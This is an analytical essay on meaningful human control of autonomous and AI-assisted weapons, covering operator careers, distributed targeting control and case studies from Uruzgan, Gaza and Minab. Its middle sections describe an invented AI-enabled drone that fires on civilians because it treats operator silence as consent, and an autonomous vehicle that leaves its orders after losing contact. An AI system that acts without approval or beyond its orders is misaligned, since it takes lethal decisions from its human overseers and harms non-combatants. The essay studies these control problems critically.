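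In the 2026 survey, people who felt supported by their leaders were less likely to feel betrayed. Support from leaders also changed how strongly events involving non-combatants were linked to moral injury, but not always for the better. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that some people may feel more pressure not to disappoint a leader they value.

Preparation might prevent some of the harm. At Holloman Air Force Base, which trains Reaper crews, the commander responsible told trainees plainly that they were going to kill and gave them a chance to opt out. Campo wanted the Air Force to make this informal talk part of the syllabus. Losing a few trainees at that point would be better than discovering years later that experienced operators were secretly changing the schedule.

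*The War You Never Leave* (2025) suggests compulsory rotation because some drone operators have spent thousands of hours in combat roles without a break. Rotation limits what operators see, but it also takes them away from the weapon whose errors they have learned to recognise. They could keep that skill by spending their time off combat teaching or testing new software against recorded mistakes. The research gives little reason to base breaks on hours alone. Bystander deaths are among the strongest predictors of distress, so a crew involved in one should have time off and a conversation with a psychologist, however many hours it has flown that month.

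The rule that suspends pilots after a diagnosis exists to keep aircraft safe, and a new career field for ground operators of autonomous weapons does not need to copy it. A service could let operators in treatment keep their specialty, pay and place in the promotion queue, and test them on simulated targets to decide whether they may return to the console. Troubled operators would then have less reason to hide their symptoms. The tests would also show whether their judgement had suffered, which symptom surveys cannot do.

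## Where operator skill cannot secure control

Even a healthy and experienced operator may have little left to decide by the time a weapon is ready to fire, because other people have already chosen the target, written the software and set how long the operator has to object. If their decisions settle the outcome, better careers would improve operators without improving control. This is the most serious objection to the claim that control depends on careers, and it comes from people who know how armed forces choose targets.

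### Control spread along the chain

Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that understanding human control should start with how armed forces actually choose targets. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post, Ekelhof draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners to follow an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, the pilot receives the coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation on which bombs to use. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the area, the computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch, typically without seeing the compound. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether the attack is lawful.

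This example involves no autonomous weapon, and the pilot has had years of training. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people, including those who set objectives, develop targets, estimate civilian harm and impose restrictions. The useful question is then how the whole organisation keeps control over its critical decisions. Ekelhof still regards the pilot's part as more than negligible, since the pilot has to bring the bomb to the right place and report where it landed. When a target appears during the flight, the pilot may have a very different role in keeping the attack lawful, although commanders may then pass on very little information.

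In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco describes how developers, commanders and operators each exercise judgement over an autonomous weapon. Developers do so when they choose the training data and design the display, and commanders when they decide whether to use the weapon and limit its area, targets and time in action. Operators guide the weapon by authorising updates or adjustments, observe what it does, and terminate attacks that go wrong. Trabucco argues that operators have the least control of the three in some ways, because the weapon may be too fast for them, the watch too long or the display too vague. Trabucco wants policymakers to acknowledge this and to use the development and command stages to make up for it.

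An earlier article by Trabucco for the Modern War Institute opens with an invented case in which an AI-enabled Reaper asks its operators to approve a strike on a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. They are still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, killing six non-combatants. The drone fired because its designers had made it treat silence as consent. A more decisive operator might have rejected the strike in time, but requiring approval before firing would have saved the six people whoever was at the console.

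### Command in place of control

Some writers would drop the idea of controlling each attack. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers weapons that act too fast for people to follow, or too slowly for anyone to keep concentrating on them. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before a mission, commanders would authorise what a weapon may do in particular circumstances. They would prepare by working with the weapon in trials and simulations that slow down a fast engagement or speed up a long patrol, so that they could judge its decisions at a human pace.

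Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a proposal based on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them decide how. They argue that constant control defeats the purpose of autonomy and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. In their fictional example, a commander sends a driverless vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital by a concealed route, and tells it to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

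An ambulance can reasonably break the speed limit, but it would be alarming if a weapon lost contact and then attacked something outside its orders because the attack seemed to serve the commander's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues want their framework to cover autonomous weapons too, but their ambulance example does not test it on a decision to kill.

Both proposals still depend on human skill, but they require it of commanders rather than operators. Devitt's commanders need long practice with the weapon before they sign anything, and Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to train realistically with machines and learn the machines' limits. Commanders would need what operators need now, including enough time in post to see the weapon fail. In the US services, the certificates that Directive 3000.09 requires for operators would have to cover commanders too.

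### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, coalition aircraft attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12. A US special forces commander on the ground believed the vehicles held insurgents trying to outflank his team. He had waited several hours before the attack while a Predator drone crew in Nevada watched the convoy.

The investigators blamed the drone crew and the command posts, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the investigators also called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the convoy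 was no threat.

The crew's language changed as its view hardened. At first it spoke of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". After the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw a man carrying a rifle, it routinely used "MAMs", for military-age males, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. Analysts in Florida were watching the same video, and their unit had doubled the staff in every position. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that the pilot and the Army captain who called in the attack disregarded warnings from analysts who had seen children. The article appears to describe the same strike, though it gives the date as February 2009.

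A better crew could probably have prevented these deaths. The actual crew had hours to look, a live picture and colleagues who disagreed with it, and no software had chosen the target. The US Air Force (2010) listed "experience levels" among the problems the investigation found, although its statement covered ground and air units as well as the drone crew.

Holder (2022) argues in *Compliance Trap* that those involved had already decided that the strike was desirable, and then described what they saw in ways that made it permissible. They identified weapons, counted the passengers as men of military age and interpreted the vehicles' movements as a flanking manoeuvre. Even a crew that plainly reported children might have met a commander looking for reasons to attack. But the investigators found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, so an accurate report would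 have told him something he needed to know.

The US commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew and to issue guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *Lavender*, an account of the Israeli target-identification program of that name, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The main check was that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew that about one in ten of the program's identifications was wrong but did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each one.

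The Israeli military denied this in a statement to The Guardian. It said it did not use an AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was a militant, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it complied with international law and the military's own rules. No public record of individual approvals shows which account is right.

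Lavender does not attack anyone, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but the officers who approved its suggestions did much the same job as an operator who approves a weapon's targets. If an officer approved 48 targets a day, 20-second checks would take 16 minutes and ten-minute checks would take eight hours. An officer whose only job was to approve targets would have had time for much fuller checks. According to the officers, the checks were short because their superiors expected them to be, so a more skilled officer would have had to defy that expectation to do better.

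The value of better careers depends on which account is true. If analysts examined every target independently, as the military maintains, their training, rest and experience would largely determine how many mistakes they caught. If they only confirmed that the target was a man, a tired novice could have done it as well as a veteran.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, the figure Iranian state media reported, and at least 123 were children. American forces believed the site was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base.

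An American analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did so here.

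There is less agreement about AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school. Officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven, which included Anthropic's model Claude, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. This does not establish that it proposed the school, or that staff would have checked the target more carefully without it. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*).

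The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. She compares Minab with the American attack on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and a strike in 2021 that killed ten Afghan civilians. The comparison shows that American forces can misidentify targets this badly without Maven's current software, but the software may still have made such an error more likely by increasing the number of targets.

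The Pentagon's findings might resolve this. But Hegseth's advisers told staff in October 2026 that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

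The launch crew probably could not have changed the outcome. The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to coordinates that planners supply, so the crew was in much the same position as Ekelhof's F-16 pilot. Even a well-rested crew with ten years' experience would not have been able to see that a school was there.

The careers of people earlier in the chain may have mattered more. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon had also assigned about 200 people to reducing civilian harm, partly by mapping where civilians were before an attack. The staff cuts that officials described to Bloomberg reduced this kind of work. Minab is therefore weak evidence that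 better operators would secure control, but fairly good evidence that neglecting a career field, in this case that of the people who check targets, can undermine it.

More staff would not have been enough without better records, because an analyst spotted and recorded the change in 2019. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software that checks targets against the same database would repeat the mistake. An automatic comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts favour, would have been more likely to find the school.

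### When skill can change the outcome

An operator's skill can affect an attack only if the operator has enough time, independent information, a working way to stop the weapon, and the standing to refuse. The cases met these conditions to different degrees.

| | Uruzgan: drone crew | Gaza: approving officers | Minab: launch crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Several hours | About 20 seconds on the officers' account | Of little use without information |
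| Independent information | Live video and analysts' warnings | Disputed | Apparently none |
| Means of stopping | Reporting doubts to the ground commander | Rejecting the target | Declining to launch |
| Standing to refuse | Could object, but did not decide | Unclear | Unclear |

The time needed depends on the check, and most of it may be needed before the operator is involved. Planners had years to find out that the building in Minab was a school, but by the day of the launch an extra minute at the console would not have helped.

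Independent information is valuable because reviews that use the same records miss the same errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and three successive reviews each catch 80 per cent of the errors that reach them. If the reviews are independent, fewer than one error gets through on average. If all three consult the same outdated database, the second and third find nothing new, and ten errors get through. An operator with a live camera who catches half of those ten prevents five wrong attacks.

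Several sources can agree and still be wrong. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ray Ramos, then a US Army Ranger platoon leader, had radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointing to an approaching enemy. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) uses the incident to argue that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat, although Ramos thinks that software able to flag contradictions might have helped him. A well-trained person with good sources made this mistake, so the case supports relying on human judgement less than it supports giving that person a source that can contradict the others.

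In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland argues that people must be able to intervene enough to meet the legal obligations they normally have in the operation. For example, a person with a duty to call off an attack on civilians needs a command that reaches the weapon before it strikes, even when the enemy is jamming the radio. If that is impossible, commanders have to restrict where and when they use the weapon.

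Designers, planners and commanders largely determine whether operators have time, information and a working stop command. Career design helps mainly by ensuring that operators are trained to use them. It has much more influence over whether an operator who wants to stop an attack can do so without harming their career.

### The standing to refuse

Rank is the most obvious obstacle. In a Reaper crew, the enlisted sensor operator often has the closest view of the target but is junior to the pilot. The analysts in Florida had even less influence over the Uruzgan strike, because they could warn the decision-makers but not overrule them. A machine's recommendation makes it harder for a junior operator to object, since rejecting it may also mean contradicting the commander who chose to rely on the machine.

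A service can give people of any rank the power to call a stop. In US Air Force training flights, any participant can end a manoeuvre by calling "knock it off", and the others must comply before they discuss it. The same rule could apply to real attacks by weapons that can wait, such as loitering munitions. Any crew member could pause the attack, and only a named officer who had heard the reason could resume it. The rule would not suit a ship under missile attack, where a mistaken pause could kill the crew.

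Operators who dissent have narrow legal protection. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, and those who disobey do so at their own risk unless the order is patently illegal. An operator who thinks the software has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher usually objects to the identification of the target, since the order to destroy launchers is lawful. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, fits this situation better because it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. US whistleblower law protects people from reprisals for reporting wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but it does not clearly protect an operator who holds fire over a doubtful target.

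Most refusals to approve a strike would probably never reach a court. The operator is more likely to get a lukewarm annual report or a worse next posting, and the commander who wanted the strike may write that report. A service could have an officer outside the unit review each refusal and record what the operator saw, and it could forbid commanders to mark operators down for refusing in good faith. The service would still have to track mistaken refusals, but it would judge each operator on the pattern over many decisions.

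Operators also need access to legal advice. The same Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders, but not to operators, who may learn of a legal opinion only through a superior who favours the attack. A direct line to a lawyer would help a drone crew that has an hour to decide, but a missile crew that has only seconds needs its advice beforehand. Lawyers could help write the rules on when to hold fire, much as Aegis officers write their doctrine statements before a deployment.

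This works only if the lawyers can also disagree without risking their careers. In February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. An operator might reasonably expect less support from the new lawyers. But even an independent lawyer can't correct factual errors in a file. A lawyer who read a file that described the school in Minab as a naval base would probably have approved the strike.

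### The last check

Even if control is distributed, there is good reason to invest in operators. Trabucco calls them the final safeguard, though not the only one. They may be the only people who see the target at the time of the attack, and so the only ones who can notice a mistake made at an earlier stage. The planners' information is already old when the weapon arrives, and by then a school may have opened, a family may have moved in, or a convoy may turn out to contain children.

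People can also become less careful when they know that somebody will check their work later. Suppose planners approve ten wrong targets in a campaign and no operator checks them, so all ten attacks go ahead. The service then adds operators who catch half of the wrong targets. If planners become less careful and approve 20 wrong targets, ten wrong attacks still go ahead, and the money spent on operators has not reduced the number.

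The remedy is to treat each justified refusal at the console as a planning failure that somebody has to explain. The planners would then learn which records were out of date, and other crews would not have to catch the same mistake. This depends on operators reporting why they refused, and they are unlikely to do so candidly if refusing has hurt their careers.
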